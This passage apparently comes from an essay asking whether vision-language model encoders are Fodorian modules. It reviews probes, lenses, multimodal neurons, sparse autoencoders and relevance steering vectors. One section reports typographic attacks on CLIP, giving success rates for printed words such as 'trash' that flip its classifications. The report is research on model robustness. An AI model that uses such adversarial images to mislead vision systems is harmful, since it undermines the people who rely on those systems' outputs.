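Encoder outputs distinguish categories much more specific than "dog". Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 species of bird and 4,271 species of plant, training a separate probe for each level of the biological classification. Probes on the encoder's output did better than the whole model, both at naming the species and at getting every level right. The whole model picked the right species from four similar options for 65.5% of the bird pictures and 41.6% of the plant pictures.

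Training data largely determine how specific the output is. In the same four-option test, OpenCLIP, a general-purpose CLIP-style encoder, scored 80% on bird species but 28% on plants, barely above chance. BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-style model for biology, scored 95% on plants. This is what one would expect from Putnam's objection. Fodor's two measures can also diverge, since training on more species can make a network's output more specific without adding any computation per image.

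Results for broad categories are harder to interpret. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, added 820 broader labels, such as "feline", to the 1,000 specific labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They scored CLIP by mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct image ranks above every incorrect one. A large CLIP model scored 65 on the specific labels and 34 on the broad ones. But when they rated each image on a broad label by its best match among the specific labels under it, such as "lion", "tiger" and "leopard" for "feline", the score on broad labels rose to 72.

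The image vectors were the same both times, so they must have contained enough to place a leopard among the felines. The weakness was in matching those vectors to the word "feline". Xu and colleagues traced the pattern to web captions, which most often use moderately specific terms. A model trained on labels that included many broad classes did better on the broad labels than on the specific ones.

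No published experiment appears to test directly whether an encoder's output favours Rosch's basic level over finer and broader levels. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) found that two complete models tend to use basic-level names, as people do. But the backbone produces those names and learned them from human writing, so the encoder's output may not show the same tendency.

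*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. People chose the odd one out of three pictures, and the researchers checked whether the distances between an encoder's vectors implied the same choice. Random guessing would match the human choice 33% of the time.

| Kind of comparison | Encoders' agreement with people | People's agreement with one another |
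|---|---|---|
| Between broadly different categories | 36–57% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 82–94% for image classifiers and contrastively trained encoders such as SigLIP; lower for others, including 70% for one trained to write captions | 89% |

The encoders resembled people most at category boundaries. This is compatible with a preference for a middle level but does not establish one. They did worst on broad relations. One classifier placed lizards near plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Fodor's explanation of the basic level would predict some trouble of this kind, since animals as a group do not share a common look.

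Training for finer distinctions may even move an encoder away from human perception. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to distinguish as few as eight very broad classes. These networks matched human similarity judgements better than CLIP or DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. A visual network can therefore come to organise pictures much as people do by learning from very general distinctions, but the encoders in vision-language models learn from far more specific ones.

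### Relations and whole objects

An input system is supposed to deliver an arrangement of things, not just a list of categories. Encoder outputs carry much of a scene's geometry. *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reviews experiments that recovered depth, surface orientation and matching points between two views of a scene. The outputs also carry attributes such as colour, though encoders differ in emphasis. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared image pairs on which CLIP and DINO disagree, and found that CLIP groups pictures by object type or written text, while DINO is more sensitive to colour schemes.

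Probes can also read spatial relations from the encoder's output. On the tests in *Sophon* (2026), probes at the top of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder recovered spatial information with 85–97% accuracy, while the full model answered only about half the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on these tests raised the model's score by about 35 percentage points but raised probe accuracy at the encoder's final layer by only 5.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of information that the encoder already supplied.

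Whether the encoder represents objects as wholes is a harder question, because its output is a vector for each patch. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe on pairs of patches to decide whether both belong to the same object. For patch vectors *x* and *y* it computes

*p* = σ((*W*₁*x*) · (*W*₂*y*) + *b*)

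where the learned matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ pick out the relevant parts of each vector. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on the large DINOv2 encoder and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in missing patches. In DINOv2 it also beat probes that compared the patches' object classes, so the vectors must contain some information about which individual object a patch belongs to. Removing this information worsened the encoder's performance on later tasks, which suggests that the encoder uses it.

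The grouping is loose, however. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probability of correctly linking two patches of one object falls with the distance *d* between them:

*P*(same | *d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*

For CLIP, the length scale *λ* was about 7.6 patches and the floor *c* was about 0.42. On DINO encoders, the probe's accuracy for patches of the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and it grouped a mug's handle with the mug as readily as it grouped two patches of the mug. The output contains more than edges and blobs, but it is not a clean list of the objects in view.

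### Three lenses on a visual token

A probe can find only what a researcher chose to label. Another approach is to find which words a visual token resembles once it is inside the backbone. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this. Each takes a visual token's vector *h* at some layer, scores it against every vector in a reference collection with known words attached, and returns the words with the highest scores.

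The embedding lens uses cosine similarity to compare each visual token with the vectors in the backbone's input table, which stores one vector per vocabulary item. This is a natural first attempt, since visual tokens enter the backbone alongside these vectors. But the table represents words without context, so "stories" has a single entry whether it means tales or the floors of a building.

The logit lens uses the output table instead. A language model normally multiplies its last layer's vector by this table to score every possible next token, and the logit lens does the same at earlier layers. It tends to work best near the end, where the vectors' format is already close to the last layer's. It can also return what might come next instead of what is there, as when it returned "potato" for a patch showing the printed word "couch".

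LatentLens compares visual tokens with words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran almost three million short descriptions of image regions through each backbone and stored the words' vectors at eight layers. A visual token can match a word's vector from any of those layers. For a patch of a building, one match was "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories, and for a patch of a church tower it was "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

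They tested 15 models. Six were existing models, and the other nine paired each of three language models with each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). In those nine, they trained only the projector, using detailed captions. For each combination of model, layer and lens, they took 100 image patches and had GPT-5 judge the five best-matching words for each patch against the picture, with the patch marked. A patch's token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the patch, expressed a related idea or named something elsewhere in the picture.

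| Lens | Source of the reference vectors | Interpretable visual tokens, average |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Input table, words without context | 32% |
| Logit lens | Output table, used to predict the next token | 24% |
| LatentLens | Words in context, from eight layers | 68% |

The judge agreed with the human annotators, who were the researchers themselves, in 84.4% of 1,020 cases, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.68. The criterion is lenient, since one loosely related word in five is enough, but it still excludes many tokens. In one model tested after only 100 steps of projector training, about 12% of tokens passed. Pass rates also vary widely around the average, from 86% in Molmo-7B to around a third in two larger existing models.

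### Why visual tokens resemble text from the middle layers

Before the backbone's first layer, the visual tokens' nearest matches were mostly words from its middle layers, typically layers 8 to 16, rather than its early ones. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. They also found it in all six existing models, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the best match was with layer 4.

This is probably because a visual token already carries information from the rest of the image when it leaves the encoder, whereas a word enters the backbone as a fixed vector and needs several layers to absorb information from the words before it. In the models with frozen backbones, visual tokens then changed little. Their cosine similarity to their starting vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while that of text tokens often dropped below 0.4 by layer 4.

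By Fodor's measure, which is how much computation an output takes, this counts against the output being shallow, since the encoder and projector deliver something that the backbone needs several layers to produce from text. But it doesn't show that they have done 8 to 16 layers' worth of computation, because the lens finds only the nearest stored vector, which may not be very close. At layer 16, the best matches in some models clustered around cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.4. Krojer and colleagues also stored vectors from only eight layers, so they could only roughly estimate which layer matches best.

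The content of the matches looks shallower than their position. Colour words and "windows" were among the most common matches, and nearly half of all matches were nouns. These are mostly everyday concepts with a characteristic look, the kind Fodor allowed an input system to deliver. But the descriptions in the collection also use mostly everyday words. A vector that distinguished two species of fern might still match only "green leaves", so LatentLens is poorly suited to finding the fine distinctions that probes detect.

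### An encoder trained without language

DINOv2 learned from images alone, yet its visual tokens were just as readable as those of CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captions and so might be expected to produce outputs that resemble words. With Llama 3 as the backbone, LatentLens found 77% of DINOv2's tokens interpretable, against 62% of SigLIP's. An encoder therefore does not need language in its training to produce vectors that a backbone can process much like words in context.

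Language entered through the projector, which learned from captions in every case. When Krojer and colleagues instead trained a projector for a CLIP encoder only to help answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to about 38%, and the remaining ones matched generic words such as "background". But when they kept the captions and replaced the three-layer projector with a single linear map, the share hardly changed. A linear map cannot do much sorting, so CLIP's vectors must already have been grouped in ways that correspond to words.

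The same is plausible for DINOv2. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) compared it with language models trained only on text, with no projector between them. They measured how often an image's nearest neighbours in DINOv2 were also its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. The two sets overlapped, and prompting the language model to imagine seeing what the caption described increased the overlap. Images and text may lead to similar groupings because both reflect the same world. This partly answers Müller's puzzle about how an encapsulated system could acquire a concept like "dog". The system may learn to group dogs together from visual experience alone, with language supplying only the name.

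Training the encoder with language still makes a difference. Models with DINOv2 encoders wrote worse captions, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8 for those with CLIP or SigLIP. When images contained printed text, the visual tokens in a model with a CLIP encoder matched the exact words, which is consistent with CLIP's multimodal neurons, while those in a model with DINOv2 matched generic words such as "screenshot".

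### Whether the backbone finishes the perceptual work

Other experiments suggest that the encoder's output is an unfinished analysis of the image. Veikherman and colleagues used the logit lens to rank vocabulary items for each visual token, checking, for instance, whether "yellow" ranked above other colours for tokens on a yellow car. Evidence for the right answer generally grew stronger towards the upper layers of the backbone. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence for material was strong early, but evidence for colour and for the object itself rose sharply only near the end. If the backbone has to compute that a patch is yellow, then part of perception takes place in the backbone.

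Much of this delay could come from the method. The logit lens compares every layer with the output table, so it can miss information that is present early in a different form. In the LatentLens experiments, fewer than a quarter of visual tokens in the early layers were readable with the logit lens, but most were readable when compared with words in context. Tan and colleagues also found that their linear probes for biological categories did about equally well on the encoder's output, the projector's output and the backbone's last layer, so the backbone added little that these probes could detect.

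The method cannot explain every delay. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) also projects visual tokens onto the vocabulary. With that one method, it finds a scene's identity from the earliest layers but its broader category only later, and in LLaVA not until the last few layers. The backbone may be inferring the broader category from the narrower one, which counts as thought in Fodor's scheme. Tan and colleagues' results on classifying animals and plants are consistent with this. When they replaced the pictures with the correct species names, Qwen2.5-VL's backbone still got every level right for only 64% of the bird questions. A probe trained on the broader labels can succeed even if the encoder has not grouped the species, because the probe learns from the labels which species belong together.

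How much the backbone changes visual tokens also depends on its training. The small changes that Krojer and colleagues measured came from frozen backbones, which had never adapted to images. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers trained the backbone on images as well, the similarity between visual tokens and their starting vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers. Such a backbone could take over more of the visual processing, so it is harder to justify drawing the boundary of the visual system at the projector.

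### What decoding cannot show

Information that a probe can read from the encoder's output may play no part in the model's answer. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they read affects what a model does, and the gap between probe and model on Sophon's tests shows how much readable information can differ from what the model uses. Veikherman and colleagues attribute most of the errors they studied to evidence that the model encodes but fails to use. For Fodor, an input system's output has to present the world to thought. If only a specially trained probe can recover a dog's breed from the vector, the information is there, but the encoder has not necessarily presented it to the backbone.

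Failure to decode information from an encoder's output is also weak evidence that the information is missing. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) notes that averaging all the patches can destroy information about where things are before the probe receives it. Its alternative gives relevant patches more weight before combining them. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which covers 14 encoders, likewise attributes probe scores close to those obtained with shuffled labels to the limits of averaged features, and does not take them as proof that the encoder lacks the information.

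Lenses made of words have their own bias, because they can describe a visual token only in words. The vector may encode the exact curve of a handle or the distance to a wall, but if no word closely matches that information, the lens will return "handle" or "wall", or nothing useful. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the many nouns among their matches may be partly due to their collection of descriptions, which mostly name objects. An encoder whose output is mainly geometric, with a few categories mixed in, could therefore look far more conceptual through such a lens than it is.

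## Multimodal neurons and features shared across image and text

### Units in CLIP's image encoder

Probes and lenses read whole vectors. A vector lists the activations of many units, and each activation is a single number that depends on the input. Some units become active mainly for one recognisable idea. If the same unit responds to an idea in both pictures and words, vision and language seem to have merged there, which looks like evidence that vision is not a module.

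Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described many such units in CLIP's image encoder. They focused on the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder was a ResNet, not a vision transformer. One unit in that layer responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders and an image of the word "spider". A person-detecting unit in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

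The researchers found the units in three ways. They adjusted an image's pixels to maximize a unit's activation, looked up the images in a large dataset that activated it most, and turned English words into pictures to see which ones it responded to. In a random sample of 50 units, 76% had one interpretable theme. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each interpretable on its own, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%.

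The images that activate a unit most can give a false impression of what else it responds to. Goh and colleagues therefore collected about 650 images across a Donald Trump unit's whole range of activation and labelled them without knowing how strongly each one activated it. Of the images that activated the unit above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Other units also respond to related subjects, such as a morning unit that responds to pictures of breakfast. The researchers compare the units to topics more than to names.

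This bears on how shallow the encoder's output is. Fodor's visual system could deliver "dog" because dogs look alike. A spider, a man in a red suit and the printed word "spider" don't look alike, so a unit that responds to all three groups them by meaning, and at least in content it is deeper than Fodor's account allows. But an input system is supposed to deliver a hypothesis about the scene, and the Spider-Man unit delivers only a topic. Its response alone is not enough to determine whether the picture shows a spider, a costume or a word. Other units may supply that information, since some respond to styles of drawing and others to typography.

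Single units also don't show everything the encoder represents. Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own. In a post published with the research, OpenAI reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but that nobody had found a San Francisco unit. That information is presumably spread over many units.

### A written label on an object

When Goh and colleagues write that a unit responds to text, they mean text in the picture. CLIP's separate text network is not used in these tests. The image encoder learned to recognize some printed words because this helped it match pictures to captions. One side effect is that CLIP classifies an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod (The Decoder shows the picture).

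To measure the effect, the researchers printed a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often the classifier switched to their target class. The classifier was a linear probe on CLIP's image encoder that classified 74.2% of images correctly before they added any text.

| Text added | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
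| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The attack texts "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs were chosen by looking for units that were sensitive to particular kinds of text. The unit for piggy banks, for instance, also responds to "price" and "cheap". The attacks are therefore some evidence that the units affect classification.

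The encoder receives both the word and the apple as pixels, so these errors are not a case of language overriding vision. They do count against domain specificity, because Fodor gave vision and language separate input systems, whereas here the same weights process objects and printed words, and the results compete. The errors also illustrate mandatory operation, because the encoder processes the word even when it is irrelevant to the task. Goh and colleagues compare this to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of ink when the ink spells a different colour. Unlike people, CLIP can't slow down to avoid mistakes, and its error rate on such pictures was very high.

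The classifier works from one summary vector per image, so its errors do not show that the encoder has lost information about the object. When the researchers printed "pizza" over an image of a chihuahua, the probability of "chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. But a vision-language model receives a vector for every patch of the image and might still distinguish the dog from the writing.

### Concept cells in the human brain

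CLIP's units became famous through a comparison with recordings from human brains. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recorded from 993 units while the patients looked at pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects. Some units were single neurons, and others were small groups that the electrodes could not separate. Of the 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to varied pictures of the same person or thing. Eight responded to a person or object and also to the written name. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters of her name.

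Like the Trump unit, these cells respond to associations. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that a cell known for responding to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Some cells also respond to spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one that was active for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her name, both written and spoken. CLIP's image encoder has no sense of hearing.

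The cells lie in the medial temporal lobe, a region usually associated with long-term memory. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that patients who have lost parts of this region on both sides can generally still perceive images. In Fodor's terms, the cells therefore probably belong to a stage after the visual input system. In one recording that fits this well, a unit responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to pictures of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. The unit may have been responding to what the patient thought the building was, although the two buildings also look somewhat alike.

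Later recordings show that these cells respond to more than what is in view. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the written name. When patients recalled the person or object, such cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the five seconds before any picture of it appeared. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of them responded to a picture that would not normally activate them, but only when the task required comparing it with their preferred concept.

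A CLIP unit cannot behave like this, because its activation depends only on the pixels and the weights, not on a task or memory. CLIP units and concept cells respond to similar things, but they differ in where they sit and what can influence them. If the brain's concept cells are compatible with modular vision, as their location suggests, then a unit's response to both a face and a name cannot by itself refute modularity. CLIP is unusual because this grouping by meaning takes place inside the image encoder.

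### Units that turn image features into words

Researchers have also found multimodal units in the language model, after the projector. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a model that combined BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text, with GPT-J, a language model trained only on text and kept frozen. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, connected the two.

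They looked for units in GPT-J that helped produce a given word in a caption. For unit *k* and word *c* they computed

*g* = *zₖ* × ∂*y_c* / ∂*zₖ*

where *zₖ* is the unit's activation on the image patches and *y_c* is the model's score for the word. The result estimates how much the score would fall without the unit. Each unit adds a fixed vector to the model's running computation, in proportion to its activation, so the researchers could also use GPT-J's output table to find the words that this vector promotes. A unit in layer 14 was active on horses and promoted "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Most of the highest-scoring units were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

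When the researchers switched off the 6,400 highest-scoring units, about 1.4% of all units of this kind in GPT-J, the probability of the caption word fell by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layers made little difference. Some drop was to be expected because the researchers had picked the units for their estimated effect on that word. But the experiment shows that the estimate works and that a small share of the units accounts for most of the caption word's probability.

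Schwettmann and colleagues found that the projected image vectors matched an image's content no better than random vectors did, and concluded that the translation from image to word happens inside the language model. That conclusion now looks too strong, because they compared each vector with GPT-J's input table, which misses much of what comparison with words in context can find. But the horse unit is certainly in the language model, and it came to prefer horse-related words before the model had processed any image.

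This model is a test case for the argument from shared units. Its encoder had no contact with language in training or in use, yet the model as a whole had units that linked pictures to words. Such units are therefore not evidence that language has influenced the encoder.

Multimodal neurons don't require paired images and captions either. In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) trained one shared network on images and text without using any pairing between them. For 690 video clips from television shows, they then correlated each unit's activation on the clip with its activation on the words spoken in it. Several units showed much stronger correlations than any unit in an untrained network, and the correlations grew during training. The correlations were mostly weaker for sarcastic remarks, where face and words tend to disagree. Weight sharing probably encourages multimodal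 units to form, since one unit can then serve both kinds of input wherever images and text have a common structure.

The clearest causal evidence comes from models that take sound as input. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, identified backbone units that were distinctive for a label, such as "happy", in both recordings and written descriptions. They used text alone to find how these units differ between labels, then shifted the units to match a target label while the model processed a recording. The shift could make one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, report a happy speaker for every silent recording, compared with 20% without it and 45% with the most effective random set of units. In two models, the shift made the target answer more likely, by significantly more than random sets did, for 35 of 48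 labels. In a third model, which also received a transcript of the speech, it did so for only 7 of 24.

So a direction learned from text can change a model's reports about audio, but the researchers produced this change by hand. It would count as penetration only if an ordinary sentence in the prompt produced it.

### Sparse autoencoders and shared concepts

Single units are awkward evidence because many of them mix ideas. One CLIP unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time, in the hope that each feature will stand for one idea. In symbols,

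*x* ≈ *b* + Σ*ⱼ* *zⱼ* *wⱼ*

where *x* is the model's vector, *b* is a constant vector, each *wⱼ* is the direction of one feature, and most of the activations *zⱼ* are zero.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on caption vectors from CLIP and three similar models. They matched features that tended to be active for the same image–caption pairs and found that the matched features often pointed in different directions. In CLIP, the activations of the image and text features for baseball correlated at 0.67, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.58. So the same concept can have a visual form and a verbal form even in the space where contrastive training brings pictures and captions together.

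This complicates any count of shared features. An autoencoder trained on both image and text vectors will tend to give one concept two features, because that reconstructs the vectors more accurately, and the count will then be too low. If the autoencoder has too few features, it will merge directions that are separate in the model, and the concept will look more unified than it is.

Counts of multimodal features inside the backbone also depend on the method. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined 5,000 features from layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger model described what a feature's most activating images had in common, and did the same for its most activating texts. If the two descriptions were similar enough, the feature counted as multimodal. They found 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal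 ones. A looser similarity threshold raised the multimodal count to 223, and a stricter one lowered it to 23. The larger model also received the accompanying question and answer when describing the images, and the accompanying images when describing the texts, which may have made the descriptions more alike.

Features also keep to a single concept less consistently for images than for text. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, scored this consistency for features in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At layer 15, the average was 0.49 for image patches and 0.87 for text. A feature for a park bench might also be active on the grass. When they trained the autoencoder to treat related neighbouring patches as a group, its features matched regions of the image better and became somewhat more consistent between image and text. The model itself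 had not changed, so part of the mixing of concepts came from the autoencoder. These studies make it likely that backbones contain some shared concepts, but they do not yet give a reliable estimate of how many.

### Different circuits for the same task

A model could have shared concepts and still process images and text with different components. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested this with five tasks, including counting objects, arithmetic and recalling facts about a landmark. Each task had two versions, which asked the same question about either an image or an equivalent text. They searched three vision-language models for the circuit behind each version, meaning the smallest set of attention heads and units that accounted for more than 80% of the model's performance.

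On average, the two circuits shared only 18% of their components. The researchers then swapped parts of the circuits to see whether different components performed equivalent functions.

| Part of the prompt | Overlap, corrected for chance | Effect of exchanging the components |
|---|---|---|
| The image or equivalent text | Near zero | Performance falls to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little |
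| The position where the answer begins | 38% | Little |

The backbone therefore processes the question and the answer in much the same way in both versions, though largely with different components, but it processes the image differently from the equivalent text. This was true even of Gemma-3, whose backbone was trained on images from the start. Visual tokens came to resemble the equivalent text only in later layers, after the relevant information had already passed from the image to the question tokens. Nikankin and colleagues compared vectors at the same layer, which does not rule out an earlier resemblance to text from other layers. When they copied the visual tokens' later vectors back into earlier layers, accuracy on the image versions rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text.

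Another comparison seems to point the other way. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the units most important for multi-step reasoning in text-only models and in vision-language models. For two models from the Qwen2.5 family, 74.5% of these units were the same. But the inputs included each model's written reasoning, so much of the overlap may come from processing text. Switching off the shared units reduced three models' accuracy to zero on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. Since some of its questions are multiple-choice, a score of zero suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers, not just that they reasoned badly.

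Nikankin and colleagues' results suggest that part of the backbone specialises in images, which gives some support for two of Fodor's marks, domain specificity and dedicated circuitry. The results do not show that this part is encapsulated, because components that work only on images could still use information from a question that came before the image.

### What shared units prove

The argument against modularity is that a unit responding to both pictures and words shows that vision and language share a representation, and that vision is therefore not encapsulated. The last step does not follow, because encapsulation does not stop another system from arriving at the same concept. Fodor's theory requires the results of seeing and reading to come together somewhere, because a person can see a horse, read the word "horse" and think about the same animal. A backbone with no shared representations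 would therefore be a poor candidate for a central system.

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a man in a red costume and writes that it shows their brother on his way to a Spider-Man party. The message does not change the activation of the Spider-Man unit in a standard encoder. If the man holds a sign reading "Spider-Man", the activation may well change, but the sign also changes the pixels.

A critic could reply that this saves encapsulation only by making the encoder's private database too large for a module. An encoder that links Trump to his associates and breakfast to mornings seems to contain a lot of general knowledge. This is a fair complaint about the encoder's depth and domain specificity. But the encoder holds its own copy of that knowledge, fixed at the end of training. If the user explains that a politician has changed parties, the backbone can use that information at once,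 but the encoder cannot. The copy also has gaps. Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP's image encoder linked words in a non-Latin script to their meanings.

Units in the backbone raise a different problem, since GPT-J's horse unit applies something learned from text directly to visual tokens. This could be thought using the output of vision, or vision drawing on the language model's knowledge. The answer depends on where vision ends, which the unit's existence cannot settle. The image-specific circuits in trained backbones give some reason to place the boundary after the projector, at least in those models.

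Evidence against encapsulation would have to come from an experiment of another kind, closer to the one Bausch and colleagues ran on patients. Fodor's conditions for showing penetration translate into four requirements:

- The image stays the same, pixel for pixel, while the text changes.
- The change appears in the units or vectors that represent the image, and not only in those that produce the answer.
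- It fits what the text is about. A question about spiders should affect a spider feature on the relevant patches more than an unrelated question of the same length does.
- It happens when the model runs normally on a clear image, without researchers setting activations by hand, and it affects what the model can report about the picture.

A standard encoder cannot meet the second requirement. Under a causal mask, visual tokens in the backbone can meet it only if the varying text comes before the image.

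## Interventions on visual tokens that follow a prompt

### A signal that marks the relevant object

When the prompt comes before the image, causal masking lets visual tokens in the backbone attend to the prompt. Song and colleagues used this order in two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, to find out what the prompt changes. In both models, the encoder never receives the prompt, so any effect of language must arise in the backbone.

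Most of their pictures were very simple, typically showing three objects that all differed in colour and shape, such as a red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross. Each object filled a block of 4 by 4 visual tokens, so the researchers knew which vectors stood for which object. The prompts came from three tasks: counting ("How many shapes are red in the image?"), yes/no questions ("Is there a circle shape in the image?") and spatial questions ("What shapes are above the green square?"). For the first prompt, only the red heart counts as relevant.

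For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell relevant objects from irrelevant ones using only the objects' visual tokens. Accuracy started near 50%, which is chance, and peaked in the middle to late layers. When they replaced the question with an empty prompt, a description of everything in the picture, or a description of objects that were not there, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. This was almost certain to happen, because neither the picture nor these prompts give any clue to the missing question, but it does show that the probe was not exploiting some regularity in the pictures.

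The rise in accuracy across layers is more informative. Whether the heart is relevant depends on whether its colour matches the colour in the prompt. A linear probe is too simple to make that comparison by itself for many colours and shapes, so the backbone must have made it and stored the result in the heart's own tokens.

### Steering the answer

A model may ignore information that a probe can read, so Song and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers. They ran the same image twice, with one prompt that made a given object relevant and one that did not, and subtracted the object's vectors in the second run from those in the first:

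*v* = average of [*h*(object, relevant) − *h*(object, irrelevant)]

Here *h* is the object's representation at one layer. The object looks the same in both runs, so most of what *h* encodes about its appearance cancels out. Averaging over many images and scaling the result to length one gives *v*, a steering vector for relevance. The researchers added a multiple of *v* to an object's tokens, or subtracted it, over 15 consecutive layers at a time. They used 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly without steering.

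| Task | Change to the visual tokens | Intended change in the answer | Success in Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting green shapes | Add *v* to a shape of another colour, or subtract it from the green one | From 1 to 2, or from 1 to 0 | About 60% |
| Yes/no | Add *v* to an object that doesn't match, or subtract it from the one that does | From "no" to "yes", or the reverse | Near 100% |
| Spatial | Subtract *v* from the correct object and add it to the one on the opposite side | From the correct object to the other one | Near 100% |

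Random vectors of the same length did worse. At high strengths they could sometimes turn a count of 1 into 0 or a "yes" into a "no", probably because they damaged the object's representation. The researchers therefore excluded any strength at which random vectors began to work. Making the model count a green shape that isn't there is better evidence for a relevance signal, because damage alone is unlikely to do that.

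A vector from one task usually worked on the other two, although the spatial vector transferred poorly to counting. This suggests that the model marks relevant objects in much the same way for different kinds of questions. Counting was the hardest task to steer, even with its own vector, and the researchers conclude that counting doesn't depend entirely on this signal.

Vectors built from coloured shapes also worked on 100 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. For one photograph, the prompt was to name everything to the left of a bottle. After the researchers moved the relevance signal to an object on the other side, the model answered "wine glass". InternVL3 gave similar results once the researchers left out negated prompts, such as "How many not circle shapes", when building the vectors. They had included these prompts for Qwen2.5-VL, but in InternVL3 the prompts spoiled the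 vectors for counting and yes/no questions.

### Amplified shapes and colours

A mark of relevance could leave the rest of an object's representation unchanged. It would matter more for Fodor's theory if language changed how the model represents the object's own colour or shape. To measure this, Song and colleagues made a concept vector for each colour and shape. The vector for red is the average representation of red objects minus the average for all objects, taken from images with no text before them. The dot product of this vector with an object's tokens indicates how strongly they represent red.

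The prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" strengthened the representation of each object's own shape and had little effect on that of its colour. A prompt about colour did the reverse, but the effect on shape was larger. Compared with the colour prompt, the shape prompt also weakened the representation of shapes absent from the picture, so it did not strengthen every shape representation.

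Prompts also affected properties they did not mention. In pictures of two overlapping shapes, a prompt to describe only the one in front strengthened the representation of that object's colour as well as its shape, compared with a prompt about the one behind. The prompt "What object is left of the blue square?" did the same for the object on the left, several layers after the relevance signal first became readable. The researchers suggest that the middle layers pick out the object and later layers sharpen the representation of its properties.

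These changes adjust the representation of the image without replacing it. In a further test, the researchers compared the vectors for 36 pictures of single objects, one for each combination of six colours and six shapes. Shape explained the similarities between the vectors better than colour did, even when the question was about colour, though the difference was then smaller.

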